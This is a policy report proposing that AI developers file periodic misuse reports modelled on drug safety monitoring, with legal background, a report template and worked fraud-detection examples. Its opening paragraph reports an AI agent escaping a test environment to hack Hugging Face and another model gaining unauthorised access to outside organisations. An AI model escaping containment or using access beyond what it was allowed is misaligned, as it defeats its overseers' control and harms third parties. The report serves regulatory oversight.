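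The first major test involves escaped models rather than misuse by customers. In the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

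A misuse case might be legally simpler because it would normally involve a model already on the market. But it could be harder to detect because scam victims, unlike the operators of a hacked platform, rarely know that a model was involved.

The office has opened some channels that do not depend on a developer's own report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on a developer's model. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office's work. Even so, three civil society groups warned in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

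Verifying the reports would take staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the Commission's AI safety unit grow to 100 people. A unit of that size could examine each report closely, since it would supervise perhaps a dozen companies. By comparison, PRAC, the EU's drug safety committee, handles about 900 periodic assessments a year.

### The US state laws

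US state laws require less regular reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

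SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They would cover a model that the developer's own researchers use to write code, for instance, but not misuse by customers. California has no equivalent schedule for reports on misuse by the public.

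SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers some misuse, including expert-level help in creating biological or chemical weapons, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion, in a single incident. Even if Date Bait had taken $5,000 a day, it would have needed about 550 years to reach $1 billion. The most common kinds of misuse are mostly too small to count under SB 53, as they are under the EU Code.

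New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Regulators could not tell from either document whether misuse was becoming more common, because a framework describes a company's plans and an incident report describes one event.

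Deadlines for reporting a single incident are much shorter than those for any of these reports. They are generally 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and between two and 15 days under the EU Code, depending on the harm.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records might find that the developer had promised to investigate every serious misuse alert but had a backlog of several months. An audit that checked only whether the company had the right written policies would miss this, just as surveys of doctors failed to reveal how many fentanyl patients lacked opioid tolerance.

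In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is voluntary and, as the headline suggests, not legally binding. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU Code.

### What the companies promise

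Anthropic has made the clearest promise of a recurring public report. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), it committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with some redactions. Each report is meant to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways people could use them to cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and to judge the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside reviewers must also examine the report with few or no redactions. As written, this commitment is closer to a periodic drug report than anything the state laws require, because it sets a regular schedule and calls for an overall judgement of risk. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, including to lengthen the interval between reports.

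Google has tied its public reports to new models. For example, it published a *Frontier Safety Framework* report when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Such a report can describe what testers got the model to do before release, but evidence of how attackers used it afterwards is more likely to appear in Google's threat trackers.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to connecting the two kinds of evidence. It lists threat intelligence, automated detection and human investigations among the sources OpenAI uses to decide whether a released model needs more safeguards. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might change that, as the EU Code requires.

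OpenAI's framework is least developed for manipulation, which includes influence operations. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines three tiers and gives examples of what a model in each could do. A model in the highest tier could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI publishes no comparable tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

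That argument is plausible, because a test can't easily predict whether a fake think tank will get its articles into real newspapers. But it makes regular reporting more important for manipulation than for the other risks, since most of the evidence will appear after release. The EU Code also requires measurable tiers for manipulation. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so it may have a more precise standard than the public does. Without a precise standard, OpenAI could document influence operations every few weeks and still have no agreed point at which it must restrict a model.

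## What a periodic AI misuse report on the drug model would contain

Researchers have proposed several AI monitoring systems modeled on drug safety monitoring. Most focus on collecting reports of individual harms, as regulators do when a patient has a serious reaction, and do not specify what a developer would put in a recurring report.

### Who has proposed drug-style monitoring

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined how the FDA's methods could inform the regulation of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

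The proposal closest to current law is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by scholars whom California's governor had asked for advice. The report recommends a government-run system for reporting "adverse events", in which developers would have to report certain harms and users could do so voluntarily. It advises starting with a few tightly defined harms, because some systems in other industries collected so much that the important reports were hard to find. SB 53 largely adopts these recommendations, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

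Some of the same scholars developed the idea further in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues), which compares 11 existing systems, including the FDA's. The paper favors reports triggered by actual events over periodic self-assessments, such as the quarterly filings companies make to US financial regulators, because event-triggered reports leave a company less discretion over what to disclose. This is a good argument against relying on periodic reports alone, though it is weaker if the regulator can also inspect the data behind those reports. A related policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), includes misuse among the things developers and users would report.

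Two papers from 2026 draw directly on drug monitoring. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers how to govern models while people are using them, and takes three lessons from drug safety:

- Regulators should monitor a system as people actually use it, which may differ from the system they assessed at release.
- A regulator can run the reporting system itself, in case a company has reason to hide problems.
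- The system must be able to find a few severe cases among many minor ones.

Ansari considers bank monitoring a closer match overall, since banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Bank monitoring may be better for catching individual criminals, but the drug model seems more useful for finding out whether a safeguard has reduced harm.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators monitor models after release and compare each age group with its own baseline. Longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers, and an average across all users could hide the difference. Evaluators would also escalate findings by severity rather than number of incidents. The proposal mainly concerns harm to a model's own users, but both ideas would work for misuse.

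The public could supply some of the evidence. In April 2025, users complained online that an updated version of ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such complaints systematically and deciding which patterns would lead to action. Public reports would reveal less about fraud, because victims rarely know whether a model was involved.

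### The ten parts

The template below is a construction from the three drug instruments. No regulator has adopted it.

| Part | Drug equivalent | What the developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| Product covered | Opening sections of the periodic report | Every model still in use, with its versions and tools |
| Reference document | Reference safety information | Known misuse, its usual rate and the safeguards in force |
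| Data lock point | EU reference dates | A cut-off date shared by all developers |
| Exposure | Estimated patient exposure | Amount of use, by access route |
| Misuse categories | Tabulated events | Interval and cumulative counts under fixed headings |
| Signals | Signal table | Signals opened, closed or still under evaluation |
| Important risks and unknowns | Safety concerns in the risk management plan | Identified risks, potential risks and missing information |
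| Safeguards | Risk minimisation plan and REMS assessment | The aim of each safeguard, and whether it met that aim |
| Benefits lost to restrictions | REMS reporting on burden and access | Legitimate work that safeguards blocked or delayed |
| Conclusions | Conclusions and actions | Proposed changes, and reasons for changing nothing |

A drug company writes one report for each active substance, but an AI developer should write a single report covering all its models, because a criminal blocked on the newest model may switch to an older one. The report would still list the figures for each model separately.

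The reference document lets the developer and the regulator agree on what counts as new. If it already covers phishing emails in 40 languages, a live phone scam in a cloned voice might be a signal, but another phishing email is not. The document a developer publishes when it launches a model would be a good start. The developer would then have to update it, attach the version in force at the data lock point and list the changes.

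All developers should use the same data lock points, such as 30 June and 31 December. If one company bans a group of scammers in March and they move to a competitor, the ban and the later activity will then appear in reports covering the same period. Each report should also revise the figures for earlier periods, because evidence of harm can arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in a database built mainly on news stories. With a delay that long, a six-monthly report would miss many of the harms from the period it covers.

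### Measuring use and misuse

Self-driving cars also show why the report needs exposure figures. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report their collisions and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of incidents in the news-based database and the number of collisions companies reported. The news-based count stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024. The mileage reports made it possible to calculate incidents per mile, which appeared to fall, although the fall could have been chance.

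For deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, the researchers had no measure of use equivalent to mileage, so they estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. AI developers can estimate use much more accurately for the models they host.

No single measure of exposure would be enough, however. An agent that spends ten hours probing a company's network and a user who asks for a pasta recipe might each count as one conversation. The report should therefore break use down by access route:

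| Access route | Measure of exposure |
|---|---|
| The developer's own apps | Active accounts and conversations |
| Direct connections for business customers | Customers, requests and, where known, the type of product |
| Agents | Tasks and hours of operation |
| Cloud companies that resell access | The same figures, supplied by the reseller |
| Downloadable models | Downloads, plus use on services that host the model |

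Developers could not supply all the data for the last two rows themselves. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting models publish periodic reports on how those models are used. These reports would include some use of downloadable models, but not use of private copies.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how companies build a model into their products, data on how people use those products, and data on incidents and their effects. Developers have plenty of the first kind and much less of the last. The report should therefore list figures on attempted misuse, such as requests for phishing emails, separately from figures on harm to victims, such as emptied bank accounts.

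The categories of misuse should be organized like the medical dictionary that drug companies use, with specific terms grouped under broader ones. "Fraud" could contain "romance scam" and "impersonating a bank", each with a written definition. The list would also have a version number, as the dictionary does. Developers could also separate scams by their apparent target, because scams aimed at older people might triple while the total barely changed.

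A periodic report can cover a broad list of events, because a developer can count 50,000 minor scams without writing a report on each one. The advice to start with a narrow list makes sense when every event requires its own report. A broader list would include the everyday fraud that falls below the thresholds in existing AI laws. Williams and Scurrell likewise recommend that regulators add up minor incidents to detect harm that builds slowly.

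### From signals to safeguards

The signal table could keep the eight fields that drug companies use and add the date of the first known misuse, so that regulators could see how long each problem went unnoticed. Developers should decide beforehand what evidence opens a signal. This could be a sustained rise in the rate for common misuse such as fraud, but one credible case should be enough for help with a biological weapon.

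The terms drug regulators use for risks need some adjustment. A potential risk would be a kind of misuse that tests or isolated cases suggest is possible. It would become an identified risk once there was good evidence that someone had used the model in causing real harm. This is a lower standard than in drug regulation, because it doesn't require proof that the harm would not have happened without the model. The developer should separately discuss whether the harm would have happened anyway and state how uncertain the answer is.

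"Missing information" would cover what the developer can't observe or hasn't checked, such as misuse in languages in which nobody has tested the classifiers, or by business customers whose prompts the developer does not keep. If 30% of a model's use comes from such customers, a low overall count of misuse is much less reassuring.

These labels describe the strength of the evidence, so the report also needs to describe the trend. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

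1. There is no evidence that it has occurred.
2. It is rare.
3. It is growing faster than use of the technology, without effective controls.
4. It is persistently common, without effective controls.
5. It is still common, but controls have reduced its rate and severity.
6. It is rare, and controls are working.

The researchers warn against assigning these phases automatically. When they applied the same rules to the news-based incidents and to California's collision reports, the phases matched in only 15% of months, and about 10% would match by chance. Experts would have to judge the phase from the exposure figures and their knowledge of how people use the technology.

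Each safeguard should have a measurable aim, a deadline and a consequence if it fails. For example, a developer might aim to ban 90% of accounts running romance scams within a week of their first scam message. If it managed only 60%, it would have to restrict bulk messaging by new accounts. The FDA had no such rule for fast-acting fentanyl.

### Counting what restrictions cost

A drug company weighs a drug's benefits for each approved use. A general-purpose model has too many uses for that, so the report should address the narrower question of what each safeguard prevents people from doing.

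Suppose a classifier blocks 10,000 requests a month for help with hacking. Reviewers examine 500 at random and judge that 150 came from people doing legitimate security work. That suggests the classifier blocks about 3,000 legitimate requests a month. If it also stops several serious attacks, blocking those requests may be justified. But if the developer could restore access for vetted security firms without letting the attackers back in, it should do so.

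Developers should also report successful appeals, delays and customers who give up. Without these figures, the developer that refused the most would look safest, and a regulator could leave a burdensome programme in place for years, as the FDA did with clozapine.

### A rise in fraud scripts: the first report

A hypothetical developer offers a model through a chat app and an API that businesses use to build it into their own software. The developer's reference document lists the mass production of scam messages as a potential risk.

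For two weeks in April, the rate of suspected fraud scripts from business accounts stays more than 50% above its six-month average. This opens a signal under the developer's own rule. Investigators find new accounts generating thousands of fake messages from banks' security departments. The developer bans the accounts, but new ones replace them within days.

The report covering January to June has to show how much of the rise is real. The developer installed a better classifier at the start of the year but kept the old one running. For both classifiers, reviewers check a random sample of the flagged conversations and correct the totals for false alarms.

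| | Previous six months | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Fraud scripts found by the classifier in use | 20,000 | 90,000 |
| Fraud scripts found by the old classifier | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Rate per 100,000 conversations, old classifier | 2 | 4 |
| Rate in the chat app | 2 | 2 |
| Rate in business accounts | 2 | 8 |

The headline count is 4.5 times as high as before. Use of the model grew by 50%, and the new classifier found 50% more scripts than the old one. After adjusting for both, the rate of fraud doubled (1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5). The whole increase came from business accounts, where the rate quadrupled. A threat report that gave only the count would have exaggerated the overall rise in the rate and left out which accounts it came from.

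The developer next looks for evidence of harm. Three banks send it 2,000 scam messages that their customers reported, and 60 closely match text the model produced. The developer closes the signal and reclassifies mass-produced scam messages as an identified risk, although the matches do not show that the scammers needed the model.

In its conclusions, the developer proposes an identity check. From 1 October, a new business account will have to pass the check before it can generate more than 100 messages a day. The developer sets three conditions in advance:

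- **Success:** the fraud rate in business accounts falls from 8 to 4 per 100,000 or lower by the end of the year.
- **Failure:** if the rate is still above 6, all new business accounts will lose access to bulk messaging.
- **Burden:** no more than 2% of new business customers should give up because of the check.

The regulator agrees and makes the check binding.

### The second report: did the check work?

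The next report covers July to December, which gives three months before the check and three months after it. The developer uses the old classifier throughout.

| | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in business accounts | 300 million | 300 million |
| Fraud scripts in business accounts | 24,000 (8 per 100,000) | 9,000 (3 per 100,000) |
| Conversations in the chat app | 600 million | 600 million |
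| Fraud scripts in the chat app | 12,000 (2 per 100,000) | 18,000 (3 per 100,000) |
| All fraud scripts | 36,000 | 27,000 |

The check has met its target for business accounts, where there were 15,000 fewer fraud scripts, but there were 6,000 more in the chat app. If those came from scammers avoiding the check, two-fifths of the drop in business accounts was fraud moving to the chat app. Overall, the number of scripts fell by 25%.

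Even that figure needs verifying, because scammers may have changed their wording to evade the classifier. The banks provide a separate test. Before the check, 40 of 1,000 reported scam messages matched the model's output, and afterwards 30 of 1,000 did. This is also a 25% fall, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. Even a real fall could have another cause, such as police arresting a large gang in October.

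The developer could have gotten better evidence by applying the check to a random half of new business accounts for the first two weeks. This would take only a few lines of code, whereas a drug company can't easily randomize a warning label. The comparison could still make the check look more effective than it was, because scammers who failed it could open another account and land in the unchecked half.

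The identity check was a greater burden on customers than planned. Of 40,000 new business customers, 2,000 (5%) gave up at this step. The developer contacted a sample of them and found that most were small firms whose local identity documents the system did not accept.

It therefore proposes to keep the check but accept more kinds of documents, and to put a similar limit on bulk messages from new accounts in the chat app. The rise in the chat app becomes a new signal, and the third report will show whether these changes worked. The regulator accepts the plan and asks other developers whether they have seen more fraud from new accounts since October, in case the scammers have moved to their models.

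### How often to report

The best timetable would combine a fixed interval, an extra report after each major release and reports on demand.

The report should be due every six months even if the model has not changed, unlike the six-monthly update in the EU Code. Three months would often be too short to introduce a safeguard and measure its effect, and after a year the developer might have replaced the model. Drug companies report less often as a drug ages, but AI developers should keep to six months unless the regulator agrees to a longer interval, for example for an old model with few users.

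After each major release, the developer would write a short report comparing actual misuse in the first 60 days with what it predicted before release. A new model can attract different users and make new kinds of misuse possible. The report would also cover new tools that greatly extend what an existing model can do, such as control of a web browser. If the regular report is due within a month, the developer could combine the two.

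The regulator should be able to put a specific question to one developer or all of them at any time, with an answer due in 30 days. If one company discovers that criminals are using agents to rob online shops, its competitors should not wait five months to reveal whether they have seen the same thing.

Developers could submit the six-monthly report within 30 days of the data lock point, since most of the data come from their own systems. The regulator would then have 60 days to reach a conclusion. If misuse began just after one data lock point, the regulator would reach its conclusion about nine months later. That is faster than the EU drug procedure but far too slow for an attack in progress, so developers would have to report serious incidents separately and act on them immediately.

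The report need not add much paperwork. According to EMA, the ICH guideline for drugs encourages companies to write sections they can reuse in other regulatory documents. An AI developer could reuse its exposure figures and signal table in the Model Report it must already submit to the EU.

### What the regulator would need

The regulator should be able to choose a random sample of conversations, check how the developer classified them, and test the classifiers. Otherwise, a developer could report little fraud because it had defined fraud narrowly or barely looked for it.

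This requires developers to keep the evidence until the regulator finishes its assessment. According to Ansari, Google's cloud platform imposes 60-day logging of prompts and responses for certain models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. If a developer deleted its logs after 60 days, a report submitted on 30 July would be backed by only June's conversations, and even those would be gone before the assessment ended. Keeping everything for longer would seriously intrude on users' privacy. Developers could instead keep a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and the records behind each signal.

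The regulator needs the authority to demand answers by a deadline and to choose from a fixed set of outcomes. It could accept the developer's plan, require a different safeguard, restrict a feature or suspend access to a model. The EU's AI Office already has comparable powers, and the drug template would add a deadline for deciding whether to use them.

**Penalties.** The law itself should make the contents of the misuse report compulsory, to avoid the gap that kept the FDA from enforcing its REMS assessment plans. Developers should be fined for late, incomplete or false reports and for ignoring an order. They should not be fined merely for reporting a lot of misuse, because that would give them a reason to stop looking for it. Gailmard and colleagues describe a precedent in US aviation, where people who report safety problems get some protection from lawsuits and from losing their flying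 certificates.

The regulator would receive the full report, and the public would receive a version without details that could help criminals or expose victims.

| Part | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Rounded totals for each access route | Exact figures, including major customers |
| Signals | Category, dates, status and conclusion | Prompts, accounts and methods of detection |
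| Safeguards | Aims and results | Classifier settings and known ways around them |
| Benefits lost | Estimated wrongful refusals and successful appeals | The sample of blocked requests behind the estimates |

California's *SB 53* already protects some AI reports in this way, by exempting reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. But if the whole misuse report were confidential, outsiders could not scrutinise a slow regulator as researchers did over fentanyl. The regulator should therefore approve every redaction and publish its own conclusion alongside the public version.

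Reviewing these reports could strain the regulator's staff and budget. A dozen developers would submit only 24 regular reports a year, but each could take much longer to check than a drug report, because the regulator would examine conversations and classifiers as well as the developer's summary. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic alone.

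Developers could pay for the work through fees, as drug companies help fund the FDA. The AI Now Institute (2024) raised ethical concerns about relying on corporate fees for testing and evaluation, since a regulator may hesitate to anger the companies that fund it. Legislators could reduce that risk by fixing the fees in law, so that a developer owes the same amount whatever the regulator decides about its models.

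## Where the drug model does not fit AI misuse

A misuse report modelled on a drug report would have some serious weaknesses, because AI models change every few months and people who misuse them try to avoid detection. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after approval, and patients usually have no reason to hide a side effect. The table ranks seven of these weaknesses, starting with the easiest to repair.

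| Problem | How far a repair can go |
|---|---|
| Models and safeguards change between reports | Nearly all the way, because the developer knows what it changed and when |
| The developer reports on itself | Most of the way, if regulators gain access to other evidence |
| A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses | Regulators can judge each safeguard, but not whether the model as a whole does more good than harm |
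| Counts of misuse depend on detection | Developers can estimate what they miss, but the estimate is probably too low |
| Monitoring intrudes on privacy | Developers can read fewer conversations, usually at some cost in certainty |
| Misusers adapt | Most repairs work until misusers discover them |
| Misuse spreads across companies and private copies | Companies can share evidence, but nobody has records of private copies |

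### Models and safeguards change between reports

Novo Nordisk sells the same molecule in every reporting period, but OpenAI's products change much faster. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses conversations with GPT-5 from August 2025, GPT-5.1 from November and GPT-5.2 from December, so a report on the second half of 2025 would have had to cover at least three models.

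Customers also switch to newer models quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most major developers. After its launch period, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left. But OpenRouter was growing so fast that a typical version still on sale after a year earned nearly as much as before. Market share can therefore make an old model look unimportant even when people use it about as much as ever.

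The pattern also depends on the task. Frontier versions lost share quickly in programming but not at all in translation. In one of OpenAI's cases, scammers posing as lawyers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, and they might have little reason to leave an old model that translates well.

If a developer combined all its models in one figure, the result could be badly misleading. Suppose it improves the safeguards on two models halfway through a six-month period, just as most users move from the older model to the newer one:

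| | First three months | Last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's share of conversations | 80% | 20% |
| Misuse on the older model, per 100,000 conversations | 2 | 1.5 |
| Newer model's share of conversations | 20% | 80% |
| Misuse on the newer model, per 100,000 conversations | 8 | 6 |
| Misuse on both models together, per 100,000 conversations | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The misuse rate fell by a quarter on each model, but the combined rate rose by 59% because so many people had moved to the model with the higher rate.

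A model can change while its name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the company's safety documents.

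Companies can also change the parts around a model, such as a classifier, the model's standing instructions, or the system that decides which model answers a request. Any of these changes could affect misuse as much as a new model does. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a company should have to disclose a change or repeat its tests if the system gains a capability, its behaviour shifts measurably, or the company replaces an important component.

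Developers could solve most of this by reporting figures for each model version as well as each model, and by dating every change to their safeguards. The regulator could then check whether a drop in misuse began when a new classifier was deployed or before that.

The regulator may also need to test an old model after the developer has withdrawn it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) cites a count of 22 retired models from three companies, with a median lifespan of 16.4 months. Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date. A developer should therefore keep reporting on a model until the last host stops offering it, and keep a working copy of the model until the regulator has assessed the final report.

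### The developer reports on itself

Drug companies also write their own reports, but they do not control all the evidence. Ansari points out that regulators run the main databases of suspected reactions, including EudraVigilance in the EU and its American equivalent. A company cannot delete a case that a doctor has sent to the regulator. US health agencies run a similar system for vaccines. Dai and colleagues describe how the agencies look for harms that people report more often than expected, then investigate further.

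Regulators can also use records that doctors, pharmacies and insurers keep for other reasons. The FDA used insurance-type data to study NAION, and prescription records showed that the fentanyl programme had failed even though the companies' surveys looked reassuring.

AI regulators have no comparable collection of data, but they could start to assemble one.

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
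|---|---|---|
| Banks and police | Scams that reached victims | They rarely know which model the scammer used |
| Cloud companies that resell models | Use that the developer may not have logged | They may be the developer's rivals or business partners |
| Public incident databases | Harms that nobody thought to look for | Unusual cases attract more attention than common ones |
| Independent testers | Whether safeguards stop known kinds of misuse | They need access and legal protection |

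Cloud companies may be the most useful source for checking a developer's figures. Google's 60-day logging of certain models, including some of Anthropic's, applies regardless of the developer's own data retention policy. A regulator could compare Google's and Anthropic's records for the same period. But Google also competes with Anthropic, so the regulator should examine the logs itself rather than rely on Google's summary.

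Incident databases are better for discovering problems than for measuring them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract public attention over the most likely or most serious ones. A database will probably include a fake video of a politician but miss a scam that costs ten thousand people $200 each.

Contracts can also discourage outside testing. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might deter independent evaluators. The study proposes legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

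An outside auditor is not independent if the developer controls the audit. According to *Open Problems*, in many early "external" audits the developer chose and paid the auditor and decided what to examine, and in some cases it could block bad results. The remedies the paper lists include a common fund to pay auditors, a roster from which the regulator assigns them in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Each new auditor needs time to understand the developer's systems, but rotation still seems worthwhile because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

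These repairs would require new laws and money, but no scientific breakthrough.

### A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses

Regulators can remove one of a drug's approved uses and keep another, but nobody approves a general-purpose model for particular tasks. Researchers can still observe what people do with it. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, from programming, which accounts for half of the traffic it classifies, to translation and trivia. A regulator could use a list like this to see which users a new restriction would burden. But it couldn't ban scammers' translations while permitting everyone else's, because the requests may look the same. OpenAI places a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees in this grey zone, which also includes requests to modify code or create a website.

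Even for a single subject, benefits and harms are hard to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. This estimate compares the number of uses, not the amount of money saved or lost.

Suppose scammers use a model to write 1,000 messages, and other people use it 3,000 times to check suspicious messages. Each scam message goes to 500 people, and one recipient in 1,000 loses $1,000, so the scams cost victims $500,000. If one check in ten prevents a $1,000 loss, the checks save $300,000. If half of them do, they save $1.5 million. The same three-to-one ratio of checks to scams can therefore mean net harm or net benefit. This calculation also ignores what scammers and their targets would have done without the model.

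Judging each safeguard separately, as the template does, is enough for most decisions, such as whether to limit bulk messages.

A regulator deciding whether to suspend a whole model could ask what users would lose by returning to the previous version or switching to a competitor, just as drug regulators consider a drug's alternatives. For many tasks the loss would be a few months of progress, which is much easier to weigh than the model's total value. The regulator still couldn't conclude that the model's benefits outweigh its risks in the way that PRAC can for a diabetes drug.

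### Counts of misuse depend on detection

Suppose 100 of every million accounts misuse a model. A developer that detects 20% of them reports 20 per million. If it installs a better classifier and detects 60%, it reports 60 per million. The reported rate has tripled, although misuse has not changed.

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts are hard to interpret for this reason. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and later reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives a figure of 1.45 million for the following six months. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

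The early figures covered violations of Anthropic's usage policy. By the second half of 2025, Anthropic also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. A person who opens an account from an unsupported country may have no harmful purpose. But the longer list cannot explain the eightfold rise by itself, because it was already in place before the rise. Anthropic may also have had more users, detected more violations or enforced its country rules more strictly. The totals alone do not show whether misuse increased, or by how much.

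The simplest way to correct reported misuse rates is to measure the share of misuse that the classifier catches. Testers could open 200 accounts and imitate known scams. If the old classifier catches 40 of the accounts and the new one catches 120, their detection rates are 20% and 60%. Dividing reported rates of 20 and 60 per million by these detection rates gives 100 per million both times, which is the true rate in this example.

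This works only if the imitations are as hard to catch as real scams. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on detecting psychological risks in chatbots' replies, warns against assuming that a classifier's calibration on test data will hold for real conversations. If the new classifier catches 60% of the imitations but only 30% of real scammers, the true rate is 200 per million, twice the estimate.

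**Comparing two detectors.** Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. They tag the animals in one sample, release them and see how many turn up in another. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the basic formula:

estimated total = (number in sample A × number in sample B) ÷ number in both

Suppose detector A finds 300 misusing accounts, detector B finds 200, and 60 are on both lists. B has found 60 of A's 300, or 20%. If B has also found 20% of all misusing accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. Together the detectors have found 440 different accounts, so they have missed about 560.

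The calculation assumes that accounts caught by A are as likely as other accounts to be caught by B, which is often false. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which applies the method to medical registries, notes that analysts can never observe the cases both sources miss and that this assumption of independence is often questionable.

| What goes wrong | Effect in the example |
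|---|---|
| Another 500 misusers know how to evade both detectors | The true total is 1,500, but the estimate stays at 1,000 |
| Both detectors look for the same phrases, so 120 accounts are on both lists | The true total is 1,000, but the estimate falls to 500 |
| The developer bans accounts that A finds before B can examine them, so B finds only 170, of which 30 are on both lists | The true total is 1,000, but the estimate rises to 1,700 |

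The developer can prevent the last error by running both detectors on the same stored conversations. The other two are harder to avoid. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that detectors of AI-written text tended to miss the same pages, which would make AI-written pages seem rarer than they are. The overlap was greatest between two detectors from the same company.

The best second source is therefore one that works differently. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by replaying AI agent sessions with a known number of actions while the logging software repeatedly failed. When the method compared the activity logs with a record of what the agents had actually changed, its 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, compared with only 10 when it used the activity logs alone. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs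 because of data problems.

An AI developer could compare its classifier's findings with scam messages collected by banks or with complaints from users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and a user reporting system, so the company already has two sources it could try to compare.

The estimate would probably still be too low, because the busiest scammers are the most likely to appear in both sources. This error may not be obvious from the result. In one of Theodoro's simulations, where the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the other record also could not show, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before. A developer should present its estimate as a likely minimum and explain which misusers both sources could have missed.

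Reviewers can also look for misuse by reading a random sample of conversations, including those that no classifier has flagged. *Predicting LLM Safety* used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. If 100 in every million conversations involved misuse, a random sample of that size would contain about 70 cases, enough for a useful estimate. If the rate were one in ten million, the sample would probably contain none. Sampling is much better suited to common fraud than to attempts to make a biological weapon. It also requires a person or another AI model to read the private conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious.

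### Monitoring intrudes on privacy

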